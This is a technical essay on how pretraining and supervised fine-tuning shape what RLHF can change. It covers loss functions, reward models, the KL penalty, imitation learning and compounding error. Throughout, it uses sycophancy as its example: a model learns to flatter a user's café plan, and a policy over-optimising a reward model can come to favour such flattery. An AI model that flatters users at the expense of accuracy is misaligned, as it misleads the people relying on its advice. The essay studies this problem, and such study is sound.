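# How pretraining and supervised fine-tuning shape what reinforcement learning from human feedback can change

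## The training stages, and what it would mean to override imitated behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which of its answers are better. Developers usually put the model through two other stages first. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to reproduce example answers to prompts. RLHF therefore starts from a model that already has a way of answering, including bad habits. Researchers still disagree about how far training on preferences can remove such habits and how far it only makes them appear less often.

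A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program draws one, appends it and repeats until the answer is complete. In reinforcement learning, a policy is any rule that maps a situation to probabilities over actions. A language model is a policy in which the situation is the prompt, $x$, and the action is the whole answer, $y$. Multiplying the next-token probabilities along the answer gives $\pi(y \mid x)$, the probability that the policy $\pi$ produces that answer to that prompt.

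An invented prompt and invented answers help distinguish the stages. Suppose a user writes, "I want to open a café that sells only cold soup. What do you think?"

### Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

Pretraining text comes from the web, books and code. Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 1*, of his course on post-training (the name for everything developers do to a model after this first phase), puts the usual amount at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, and estimates that laboratories gather and filter ten to twenty times as much as they use. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so as to lower the next-token loss:

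$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pretrain}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x_t$ for the token at position $t$ of a document, and $x_{<t}$ for all the tokens before it. The logarithm is natural. A position adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave that token 0.01. Nobody grades answers at this stage, so the training signal comes from the people who wrote the documents and, indirectly, from the developers who chose which documents to keep.

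The result is a base model, which continues text. It might continue the café prompt with "Has anyone here tried something similar? Mods, please move this if it's in the wrong section," because on the web a line like the user's often opens a forum post. Lambert's RLHF Book gives a real example. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note about the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model from the same family, answers the same prompt in two sentences.

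Some developers add a phase called midtraining, which continues next-token training on selected or synthetic documents before the model is trained on any chat answers. Wolfe describes in *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance* how the base models of Olmo 3, a fully open model family, go through general pretraining, midtraining on targeted data, and a phase that extends how much text they can handle at once, before post-training.

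SFT keeps the loss and changes the data. The training set now consists of prompts $x$ paired with example answers $y^\star$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,\,y^\star)} \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y^\star_t \mid x,\, y^\star_{<t})$$

The inner sum runs over the tokens of the answer. Developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss, so the model learns to write responses but not prompts. They also use a much lower learning rate than in pretraining, by one to two orders of magnitude according to Lambert in *Lecture 2*.

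*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the recipe that became the template for later work, in which the training signal came from people. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote answers to their own prompts and to prompts submitted by customers. The SFT set held about 13,000 prompts. Current sets are far larger and mostly synthetic, so the example answers often come from language models with their own habits of tone. Tülu 3, for example, used about a million examples, many of them written by other models.

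After SFT, the model answers the café prompt. Suppose it answers, "What a wonderful idea! Cold soup is healthy and refreshing, and nobody else in town is doing it. Your customers will love it." A model will tend to answer like that if the example answers it was trained on tended to open with praise. Pretraining and SFT both fit the model to text it didn't generate, though whether that makes them imitation learning in the technical sense needs a separate argument.

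### Reward model, penalty and reinforcement learning

Preference training covers any training on judgements of which answer is better. RLHF is the form that starts by turning those judgements into a score. The SFT model produces several answers to one prompt, and people rank them. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine answers for each of about 33,000 prompts, which yields 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. Lambert notes that much of this feedback now comes from AI systems.

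The comparisons train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. It is typically a copy of a language model with the final layer replaced. Its loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the chance that a judge prefers one item to another:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

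The answer the judge preferred is $y_w$ and the other is $y_l$; the symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to". The reward model, with weights $\phi$, gives each answer a score $r_\phi$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of one point gives 0.73. Training averages the loss over all the comparisons. The loss depends only on differences in scores, so adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt would not change it.

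Then comes the reinforcement learning. The policy, which starts as a copy of the SFT model, writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, in the original recipe) shifts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 customer prompts here and no human labels at all. People's judgements reach the policy only through the reward model. The objective is

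$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

The first term is the average score ($\mathbb{E}$ means "average over") when prompts come from the set $D$ and the policy under training writes the answers. The second is a penalty for change. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model as it stood at the start, and the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far the trained policy has moved away from it:

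$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty per nat, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to where it began.

Suppose every answer to the café prompt is either flattering or frank, and training reduces the SFT model's rate of flattery from 60% to 10% without changing anything else about the answers. The divergence is then $0.1 \ln(0.1/0.6) + 0.9 \ln(0.9/0.4)$, or about 0.55 nats. (Swapping the two policies gives 0.75, so the divergence is not a true distance.) If a frank answer scores 1 and a flattering one 0, the average score rises from 0.4 to 0.9, a gain of 0.5. With $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.055, much smaller than the gain. With $\beta = 2$ the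 penalty is 1.1, which exceeds the gain, so the original SFT model does better on the objective than the trained one.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on answers like those it learned from, so a policy that moves far from such answers can get high scores for bad text. Without the penalty, the policy may also end up producing only a few high-scoring answers. Ouyang and colleagues also kept the model close to its earlier training by mixing ordinary pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning, and they called this version InstructGPT.

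If the contractors preferred candour, the café prompt might now get the reply "Cold soup will sell in July. I would worry about January, so before you sign a lease, work out whether six good months can pay for twelve." But preference training may not encourage candour, because people often enjoy praise, and a reward model fitted to their choices can score praise highly. Lambert lists sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy) among the problems that occur when a policy optimises a reward model too hard. Preference training can introduce flattery as well as reduce it, so a researcher who finds flattery in a finished model has to work out which stage it came from.

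Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which optimises the same objective by training the policy directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, with both probabilities measured against the reference policy. DPO needs no separate reward model and generates no new answers during training.

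### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Much of the recent evidence on what reinforcement learning can change comes from a related method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a program checks the model's answer by comparing it with the known solution to a mathematics problem or by running tests on code. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) gives the objective as the average of $r(o,a)$, where $o$ is the model's output and $a$ is the reference answer, with no KL term.

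Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* that many recipes for reasoning models dropped the penalty to speed up learning, and that recent models built to use tools, including GLM-5 and Kimi K3, train without it. According to the RLHF Book, it remains the most popular way to restrain the policy in RLHF proper as of 2026. So a finding about how far a policy moves under verifiable rewards may come from a run without an explicit penalty, in which case it does not show what the same policy would do with $\beta$ switched on.

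The reward also differs, since a checker is close to exact on the problems it covers, while a reward model is a fallible stand-in for human judgement. A model may be unable to solve an equation, whereas a model that flatters can nearly always produce a frank sentence, and the issue is which of the two it tends to produce. The dependence on sampling does carry over, since both methods learn from answers the current policy generates.

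Real pipelines combine these methods. Tülu 3 went through SFT, then training on about a million preference pairs, then a small run with verifiable rewards on about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek R1, as Lambert describes it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, alternated between SFT and reinforcement learning. It started with SFT on reasoning samples, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning. The developers then filtered that model's answers into a new SFT set of about 800,000 samples, and a last round of reinforcement learning combined checkers with preference rewards. In such a pipeline, the "imitated" behaviour a model has at the start of preference training may itself come from earlier reinforcement learning.

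### Four tests of removal

In the simple case, the SFT model learned flattery from its example answers, and preference training then worked against it. Preference training overrides the flattery if it lastingly removes or replaces it. If it only changes how often the flattery appears or what triggers it, and the model can still readily produce it, then it has reshaped the flattery. A drop in the rate of flattery from 60% to 1% is consistent with either. Telling them apart takes four separate measurements, which can disagree.

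It is easiest to measure whether the behaviour has become rare in ordinary use. Researchers can collect prompts like those users send, have the model answer them before and after training, and have people or another model count the flattering answers. The count is reliable only if the prompts cover the range of things users ask about. A model that has become frank about business plans may still overpraise poems if the preference data included few poems.

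Rarity is weak evidence about residual probability, which is whether the model still gives flattery a non-negligible chance. If one answer in a thousand flatters, a test of 200 answers will contain no flattery about 82% of the time, yet a service that produces a million such answers a day will send out about a thousand flattering ones. Researchers can look for residual flattery by drawing many more samples, reading the model's probabilities for flattering openings directly, or choosing prompts that invite praise. Suppose the café owner adds, "My mother has put her savings into this," and the flattery rate jumps from 1% to 50%. Training has then changed what triggers flattery, which meets the rarity criterion even though its residual probability is still too high. Since a language model's probabilities are in practice never exactly zero, and the optimum of the RLHF objective only rescales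 those of the reference policy, "negligible" needs a threshold set before testing.

Researchers can also test whether the mechanism behind a behaviour survives inside the network. Suppose they find a pattern of internal activity in the SFT model that rises when a user seems to hope for praise, and show that strengthening it produces more flattery. They can look for the same pattern after preference training and strengthen it again. If the flattery returns, the mechanism has survived and something downstream had been suppressing its effect. This can be true even of a model that very rarely flatters users without this intervention.

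However, surviving machinery is not always a fault. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should represent the misconception but should not assert it in half of its answers. Similarly, a model needs some representation of flattery to write a fawning courtier in a play. The machinery is worrying if it still pushes the model towards flattering the user, and an experiment that only detects a representation of flattery cannot show whether it does.

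The last test is for relapse under light further training. Researchers fine-tune the frank model on, say, fifty flattering answers and check whether it returns to its old rate of flattery. The experiment needs a control, because enough examples will teach almost any model to flatter. If a comparable model that never had the habit needs a thousand examples to reach the rate that this one reaches after fifty, the earlier training still affects this model. A stricter version uses data with no flattery, such as answers to tax questions, so that if the flattery returns, the new examples cannot have taught it.

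Finding the old mechanism in a model also doesn't always predict how easily the behaviour will return. A model that still represents the courtier may need as many examples as the control before it flatters anyone, in which case the surviving representation did little to preserve the habit. Or researchers may find no trace of the mechanism and still see the flattery return after fifty examples, most likely because they looked in the wrong place.

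## Are pretraining and supervised fine-tuning imitation learning?

In imitation learning, a program learns a task from recordings of an expert doing it. The program is given what the expert did in each situation but gets no score. It succeeds if it would do about as well as the expert under a scoring rule that it has no access to. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) lists self-driving cars, helicopter flight, game playing and text generation among the uses of imitation learning. Demonstrating such tasks is often easier than designing a reward for them.

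The simplest imitation learning method is behaviour cloning. It splits recordings of an expert into pairs of situation and action, then trains an ordinary predictor to output the action given the situation. A cloned driver, for example, learns from camera images to output the steering angle that a human chose, and never drives during training. Interactive methods, the best known of which is DAgger, let the learner drive and ask the expert what they would have done at each point.

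### The formal match

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, set out how language modelling fits this scheme. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token. The transition, which in driving depends on the car and the road, consists of appending the token to the text. The language model is the policy, and whoever wrote the training text is the expert. Behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss then minimises

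$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{H} \log \pi_\theta(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)$$

where $s_t^i$ and $a_t^i$ are the state and the expert's action at step $t$ of demonstration $i$, $n$ is the number of demonstrations, and $H$, the horizon, is the number of steps in each. If the state is the beginning of a web page and the action is its next token, this is the pretraining loss term for term. If the state is a prompt plus the beginning of an example answer, it is the SFT loss.

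For their analysis, Arora and colleagues measure error at each step as the expert's log-probability for the next token minus the model's, averaged over the tokens the expert might write. That is a KL divergence from the expert to the model. It differs from the cloning loss only by a constant, so the same weights minimise both. (The KL penalty in RLHF averages over the trained policy's own answers, whereas here the average runs over the expert's.)

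Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning also share imitation learning's goal. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) consider every possible rule for scoring a text from 0 to 1. The furthest a model's average score can fall below that of the expert it learns from, under any of these rules, equals the total variation distance between their texts, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of texts. So doing as well as the expert under an unknown scoring rule is the same problem as reproducing the distribution of the expert's texts.

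### How errors compound

The model trains only on prefixes written by the expert, but when it generates text, the prefix includes its own tokens, a mismatch known as exposure bias. Similarly, a small steering error takes the cloned driver towards the edge of the road, where the human never drove, so the recordings don't show how to get back.

According to a well-known argument, long outputs are almost certain to contain an error. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) traces this argument to a 2023 post by the computer scientist Yann LeCun. Suppose each token has a 0.001 chance of being wrong, regardless of the tokens before it. Then 1,000 tokens are all correct with probability $0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$, so the chance of at least one error is 63%. At 5,000 tokens it is above 99%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) reverses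 the calculation to find how many steps a model can complete without error. With accuracy $p$ per step, a model completes $\ln s / \ln p$ steps with probability $s$. If each token is a step, a model with an error rate of 0.001 has an even chance of completing about 693 tokens. Reducing the error rate to 0.0001 raises that to about 6,930, so a small gain in accuracy allows a much longer output.

The calculation assumes that the error rate never changes and that errors can't be repaired. Sinha and colleagues adopt both assumptions only for illustration, and their experiments contradict the first. Arbuzov and colleagues argue that serious errors are concentrated in tokens that depend on distant context, which make up about 9% of natural text by one measurement. If only 90 of the 1,000 tokens could be wrong, each with probability 0.001, the chance of at least one error would be about 9%. Their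 paper reports no new experiments, and nobody has measured its error rates together on one benchmark, so I give little weight to the particular curve they propose.

The naive sum also ignores what an error costs. The classical analysis of behaviour cloning, by Ross and Bagnell in 2010, deals with that. If $\epsilon$ is the average error per step on the expert's own prefixes, the total error over $H$ steps lies between two bounds:

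$$H\epsilon \;\le\; \text{total error} \;\le\; H^2\epsilon$$

A 1,000-token answer with an error rate of 0.001 per token has one bad token on average if every error stays isolated. If the first error makes every later token bad too, the average is about 368. While errors are rare, doubling the length roughly quadruples the average number of bad tokens in this second case, because there are twice as many places where the first error can occur and twice as many tokens it can affect.

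Arora and colleagues looked for this growth in the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The model continued 20,000 passages from openings of 50 tokens, and a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on the same source served as the expert. Accumulated error grew almost with the square of the length. Accumulation raised total error by 61% when the model always took the most probable token and by 39% with ordinary sampling. These figures are weak evidence about the size of the effect in current systems, because they come from a very small model measured against another GPT-2.

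### What the horizon theorems require

Foster and colleagues showed that quadratic growth is not inherent in cloning. Their theorem concerns the log loss. Let $\Pi$ be the model class, meaning all the policies that the network could represent, and let $R$ be the largest total reward a text can earn. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same state, the cloned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

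$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

$J$ is the average total reward, $\pi^\star$ is the expert, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class, which measures the class's complexity. The horizon does not appear in the guarantee. If a grader gives each answer a single score between 0 and 1, then $R = 1$, and the same number of demonstrations gives the same guarantee for answers of 100 tokens and of 10,000, as long as the longer answers don't need a more complex class.

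The log-probabilities of the tokens add up to the log-probability of the whole text, so minimising the log loss fits the distribution of whole texts. The proof also considers whole texts, using the probability that expert and clone differ anywhere in a text. Until they first differ, they have produced the same prefix, so it doesn't matter which of them wrote it, and the calculation doesn't involve the unfamiliar prefixes behind the older bound.

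The guarantee requires that the class contain the expert and that the steps share parameters, as they do in a transformer (the usual network design for language models), which applies the same weights at every position. The guarantee is weaker when the expert's choices vary, as human writers' do. The shortfall then shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, and if each token has its own reward, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with $H^2$. If there is a single reward for the whole answer, that number still doesn't depend on the horizon $H$.

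Foster and colleagues tested the theorem on strings of brackets. They trained a small GPT-2-style model to close every open bracket in the right order, then trained a second model of the same design on the first one's output. With the number of demonstrations fixed, the second model did worse on longer strings. They attribute this to longer strings needing a more complex policy, and a rough measure of the first model's complexity did rise with length. In a walking simulation and an Atari game, where a longer run is no harder per step, performance didn't fall as runs grew longer. Ordinary writing is probably more like the bracket task, because a long argument has more to keep consistent.

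Web text is also unlikely to meet the condition that the class contains the expert. Rohatgi and colleagues worked out what happens without it. They use the squared Hellinger distance $D_H^2$, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, and ask how much worse the trained model is than the best model in the class:

$$D_H^2(\hat\pi, \pi^\star) \;\le\; C \cdot \min_{\pi \in \Pi} D_H^2(\pi, \pi^\star) + \text{(an error that vanishes with more data)}$$

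For next-token prediction with the log loss, $C$ can grow in proportion to $H$. If the best available model is at a distance of 0.0001, training on texts of 1,000 tokens may produce one at about 0.1, ignoring constants, and more data does not remove the difference. This could happen if one model reproduces nearly every text perfectly but is badly wrong throughout a rare few, while another is slightly wrong at every token. The first model's log loss adds up over every token of the rare texts, so it can exceed the second's even though the second model's texts are worse overall.

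Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that no loss made up of separate token-level terms can avoid this growth in the worst case. Their proof uses a model class that, unlike a transformer, has separate parameters for each position, and it assumes an extremely small mismatch between that class and the expert. A method that compares whole sequences avoids the growth but needs an impractical search. For one simple family of models, they show under a standard cryptographic assumption that no efficient algorithm can bring $C$ close to a constant.

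So cloning can leave errors on prefixes that the model writes and the expert would not. Preference training, at least with RLHF, can correct some of these errors because it scores text that the model itself has written.

### Text with no single expert

Calling pretraining imitation suggests that there is somebody to imitate, and the web has a very large number of authors. Formally this is no obstacle, because the expert can be a mixture:

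$$\pi^\star(a \mid s) = \sum_k P(k \mid s)\, \pi_k(a \mid s)$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the policy of author $k$, and $P(k \mid s)$ is the probability that author $k$ wrote the text so far. Foster and colleagues allow any expert policy, including variable or bad ones.

Suppose 70% of the forum users who might answer the café prompt would flatter and 30% would be frank. A perfect clone would flatter in 70% of its answers, though perhaps no individual user does. The mix of likely authors changes as the text grows. Once an answer begins "I ran a café for six years and", the author is more likely to be someone with experience, so the model continues as such a person would. A different prompt can therefore change how often the model flatters without further training. Some researchers describe what a model learns from imitating many authors as a set of personas.

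The reply stretches the word "expert". One can write any distribution over sequences as a policy of this kind, including the log of an automatic weather station, which has no skill or purpose. The formal match supports the prediction that a well-fitted base model will produce continuations of a text in roughly the proportions found in its data, but it doesn't establish that the model has learned from anyone the way an apprentice does.

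### Predicting an author and being one

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, objects to the label for a different reason, arguing that predicting text can be harder than writing it. One example is a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The author picked 53 and 61, multiplied them and wrote 3233. A model that has read "3233" must factor it to predict what comes next, and for large enough primes that is far beyond the model's ability. Someone who only needed to write a convincing list could pick the primes first, as the author did. Yudkowsky makes the same point about the results section of a scientific paper, where the model has to predict an outcome that the researchers only had to report, and about text that someone revised for days. He adds that a model that predicts human mistakes need not be prone to them, just as an actress can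 correctly play a particular person's mistakes without tending to make them herself.

He concludes that the training task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if GPTs came to think as humans do. In the discussion below the post, he explained that he was arguing against the claim that a model trained on human text can't become more capable than the people who wrote it. The argument works against that claim, since the loss keeps falling as prediction improves beyond human level.

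The title *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* makes a stronger claim, and several readers objected to it. One commenter replied that brains also minimise errors in predicting their senses, a task that likewise has no upper limit on skill, and that we can infer very little about what a real network will do from the minimum of the loss function it was trained on. Another accepted that the training task is prediction but found no argument that the resulting model is a predictor. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* similarly argues that people are predictors of their next sensation at the same level at which a language model is a next-token predictor.

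I don't think prediction and imitation are alternatives in the technical sense of imitation learning. An engineer who clones a driver's behaviour trains a model to predict the driver's actions, and the model counts as an imitator because the car acts on those predictions. A language model also learns by prediction, and sampling from it turns the predictions into behaviour. Yudkowsky's example does show a difference in information, though, because the author knew the primes before writing their product, while the model has to predict the primes from the product.

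### What the author knew and the text omits

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows that missing information can mislead even a model that fits its training data perfectly. In its example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and an expert who knows which is which always opens the right one. The model learns from recordings of the expert's choices and their outcomes, which leave out what the expert knew. The expert opens each box in half of the recordings and always finds the prize. A model that fits these recordings perfectly will choose a box at random and then predict a prize with certainty, when the correct prediction is 50%.

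In the notation of causal inference, the model uses $P(\text{prize} \mid a) = 1$ when it should use $P(\text{prize} \mid do(a)) = \tfrac{1}{2}$. The $do$ marks an action that the agent chose itself. Unlike the expert's choice, such an action carries no information about where the prize is.

A second example shows how the mistake builds up. A machine has five levers. The best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which lever is best but pulls it only 60% of the time, and pulls each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the model pulls lever 3 and wins nothing. A pull by the expert would multiply the odds that lever 3 is the best, compared with any other lever, by 6. The failure multiplies them by one third. A model that counts its own pull as the expert's therefore doubles the odds on lever 3 after losing. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls by such a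 model, and in two of them it mostly pulls a wrong lever. In three runs where the model does not count its own pulls as evidence, it moves towards the best lever each time.

In language, the missing information is whatever the writer knew or intended. A forum user who writes "There's nowhere else to get lunch on your street" has presumably looked. When a model samples the same sentence, it continues as if somebody had looked. Human annotators of chess games had the board in front of them, but one commenter on Yudkowsky's post describes ChatGPT annotating a game, writing that the queen was captured when it was not, and continuing on that basis.

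Ortega and colleagues point out that more data or a more expressive model would not remove this bias, though they say it is small when the text reveals most of what the writer knew. Exposure bias is different, because a clone that fitted the expert perfectly would have none.

The objection is also limited to cases where the outcome comes from outside the model, as when a user reports a frog or a program returns an error. If the model writes both the choice and the outcome, a perfect clone should produce sentences like "She opened box 1 and found the prize", because the recordings are full of such stories. Pretraining is still imitation learning on this account, but a perfect imitation of written text would make a poor assistant.

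Sinha and colleagues have measured something close to this in current models. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to short words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but by turn 15 even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having got every total right. To find out why, they rewrote the conversation history to include a chosen share of wrong totals. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat below its starting level, and it fell further as the share of planted errors rose, even in larger models.

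They suggest that next-token training is the cause, since a document full of mistakes usually goes on to contain more. If so, the model is still imitating its training data, and it follows its own mistakes with more as it would a careless author's. Exposure bias would produce a similar pattern, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. Models that reason at length before answering did not show the effect, so pretraining does not make it inevitable.

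The label "imitation learning" fits pretraining as imitation of how people write, but fits much less well as imitation of what they were doing when they wrote. The person who wrote a soup recipe had cooked, while the model is trained only on the text. For writing, though, the text so far and the rule "append the token" are a complete environment. The model doesn't interact with that environment during pretraining, which is normal for behaviour cloning, since a driving model trained this way doesn't drive during training either. As a result, the training data contains no responses to the model's own actions. It may describe a café owner who followed some advice and went bankrupt, but the model didn't give that advice.

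### Supervised fine-tuning and its borderline cases

SFT fits the label "imitation learning" better than pretraining does. People write the answers for the model to copy, usually following written instructions, and the prompts resemble those that users will send.

The problem of hidden information remains. Suppose a contractor knows, or looks up, the year a famous café opened and puts it in an answer. A model that lacks this fact can still lower its loss by learning to give a year confidently, which copies the form of the contractor's answer without the knowledge behind it.

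Much current SFT data comes from other models, and training one model on another's output is called distillation. In one respect this is the purest case of behaviour cloning, because the expert is literally a policy. Developers with full access to the teacher can read its probability for every token and sample its continuation of any prefix, including one the student wrote. Training on continuations of the student's prefixes would make the procedure interactive, as in DAgger. Rohatgi and colleagues show that the teacher's probabilities also help with the plain log loss, which can fail badly when the student gives almost no probability to a token the teacher uses. Mixing some of the teacher's probability into the student's inside the loss removes that failure, though error still grows with sequence length.

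In distillation, whether the class contains the expert depends on the student and teacher networks. A student with the same design as its teacher can in principle match it exactly, as in the bracket experiment, but a much smaller one often can't. Rohatgi and colleagues give this as an example of the mismatch that lets errors grow with length. Distillation also complicates the idea of imitated behaviour, because the teacher may have gone through preference training. If that training taught the teacher to flatter users, the student can learn to do the same by cloning alone.

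In the other borderline case the model supplies its own examples. Developers sample several answers to each prompt, keep the good ones and run SFT on those. The loss is still the cloning loss, but no outside expert appears in the data. If a checker keeps an answer when $r(x,y) = 1$ and discards it when $r(x,y) = 0$, a perfect fit to the kept answers gives

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{old}}(y' \mid x)\, r(x,y')}$$

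This is the old policy restricted to answers that pass. On average, the first training step on these answers moves the weights in the same direction as the simplest policy-gradient algorithm in reinforcement learning would with $r$ as the reward. The procedures diverge after that because SFT keeps fitting the same batch, while reinforcement learning usually samples new answers.

Repeating the cycle of sampling, filtering and fine-tuning makes supervised fine-tuning resemble reinforcement learning again. Suppose the model flatters in 60% of its answers to the café prompt, and a grader keeps the franker answer of each pair. The grader keeps a flattering answer only if both answers flatter, which happens 36% of the time. If the model fits the kept answers exactly, three rounds take the rate from 60% to 36%, then 13%, then about 2%. Each round uses the supervised fine-tuning loss, but the change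 comes entirely from the grader's preferences. The filter can only promote answers that the model already produces, which is also true of reinforcement learning. Unlike RLHF, it has no explicit penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

Most of DeepSeek R1's 800,000 samples belong to both borderline cases. About 600,000 are reasoning samples, which were filtered from the answers of an earlier model in the same pipeline that had already gone through reinforcement learning. The other 200,000 or so came from the pipeline of a different model, DeepSeek-V3, and included some of its SFT data. It helps to describe such a stage's loss and the source of its data separately, as the table does for each kind of training, with RLHF added for comparison.

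| Training | Objective: fit given text with the log loss | Data: examples from outside the model | Expert: an identifiable demonstrator | Interaction: learns from its own outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Yes | Yes, mostly written for other purposes | Only as a mixture of authors | No |
| SFT on human answers | Yes | Yes, written to be copied | Yes, though with knowledge the model may lack | No |
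| SFT on another model's answers | Yes | Yes | Yes, a policy that developers may be able to query | Only if the teacher responds to the student's text |
| SFT on the model's own filtered answers | Yes | No | No, only the model and a grader | Yes, between rounds |
| RLHF | No, it maximises a score minus a KL penalty | No, apart from prompts and the judgements behind the score | No | Yes |

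## How the penalty for leaving the starting model limits change

A short formula gives the best possible policy under the RLHF objective, so we can calculate exactly how much the KL penalty limits change.

### The best policy under the penalty

Take one prompt $x$, and suppose training can set the probability of each answer freely, as long as the probabilities sum to one. Let $\rho_y$ stand for $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which is how many times as probable the answer is under the new policy as under the reference. The objective for that prompt is then

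$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\big[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \rho_y \,\big]$$

Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, finds the maximum with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which enforces the condition that the probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative for each answer to zero gives

$$r(x,y) - \beta\,(\log \rho_y + 1) - \lambda = 0$$

Since $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are the same for every answer, $\log \rho_y$ must equal $r(x,y)/\beta$ plus a constant. Taking exponentials gives the optimum:

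$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective is strictly concave, so it has no other maximum. The optimum multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that depends only on its reward, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Two answers with the same reward therefore keep the same relative frequency as in the reference model. If the SFT model writes frank answers as bulleted lists three times as often as in prose, and the reward model scores both formats equally, the optimal policy will also write lists three times as often.

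For a given starting model, the optimum depends only on the ratio of reward to $\beta$. Doubling every reward and doubling $\beta$ leaves it unchanged, so a value of $\beta$ from one project is of little use in another whose reward model uses a different scale.

### The starting policy as a prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule. In Bayesian inference, a posterior probability is proportional to a prior probability times the likelihood of the evidence. Here the reference policy is the prior, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ takes the place of the likelihood, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. Substituting $\pi^*$ into the objective gives

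$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy being trained, so maximising the objective is the same as moving the policy as close as possible to the posterior.

The analogy with Bayesian updating is loose. The reward is not observed evidence, and the developers set its weight by choosing $\beta$, so Fan calls $e^{r/\beta}$ a pseudo-likelihood. Ordinary evidence also accumulates, whereas training longer against the same reward does not move the optimum unless the developers replace the reference model with a newer copy of the policy.

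The analogy does explain why an answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero. A Bayesian who gives a hypothesis a prior probability of zero will reject it whatever the evidence. Similarly, no finite reward can change the product when the reference probability is zero. The KL term leads to the same result, since a policy that gave such an answer a probability above zero would incur an infinite penalty.

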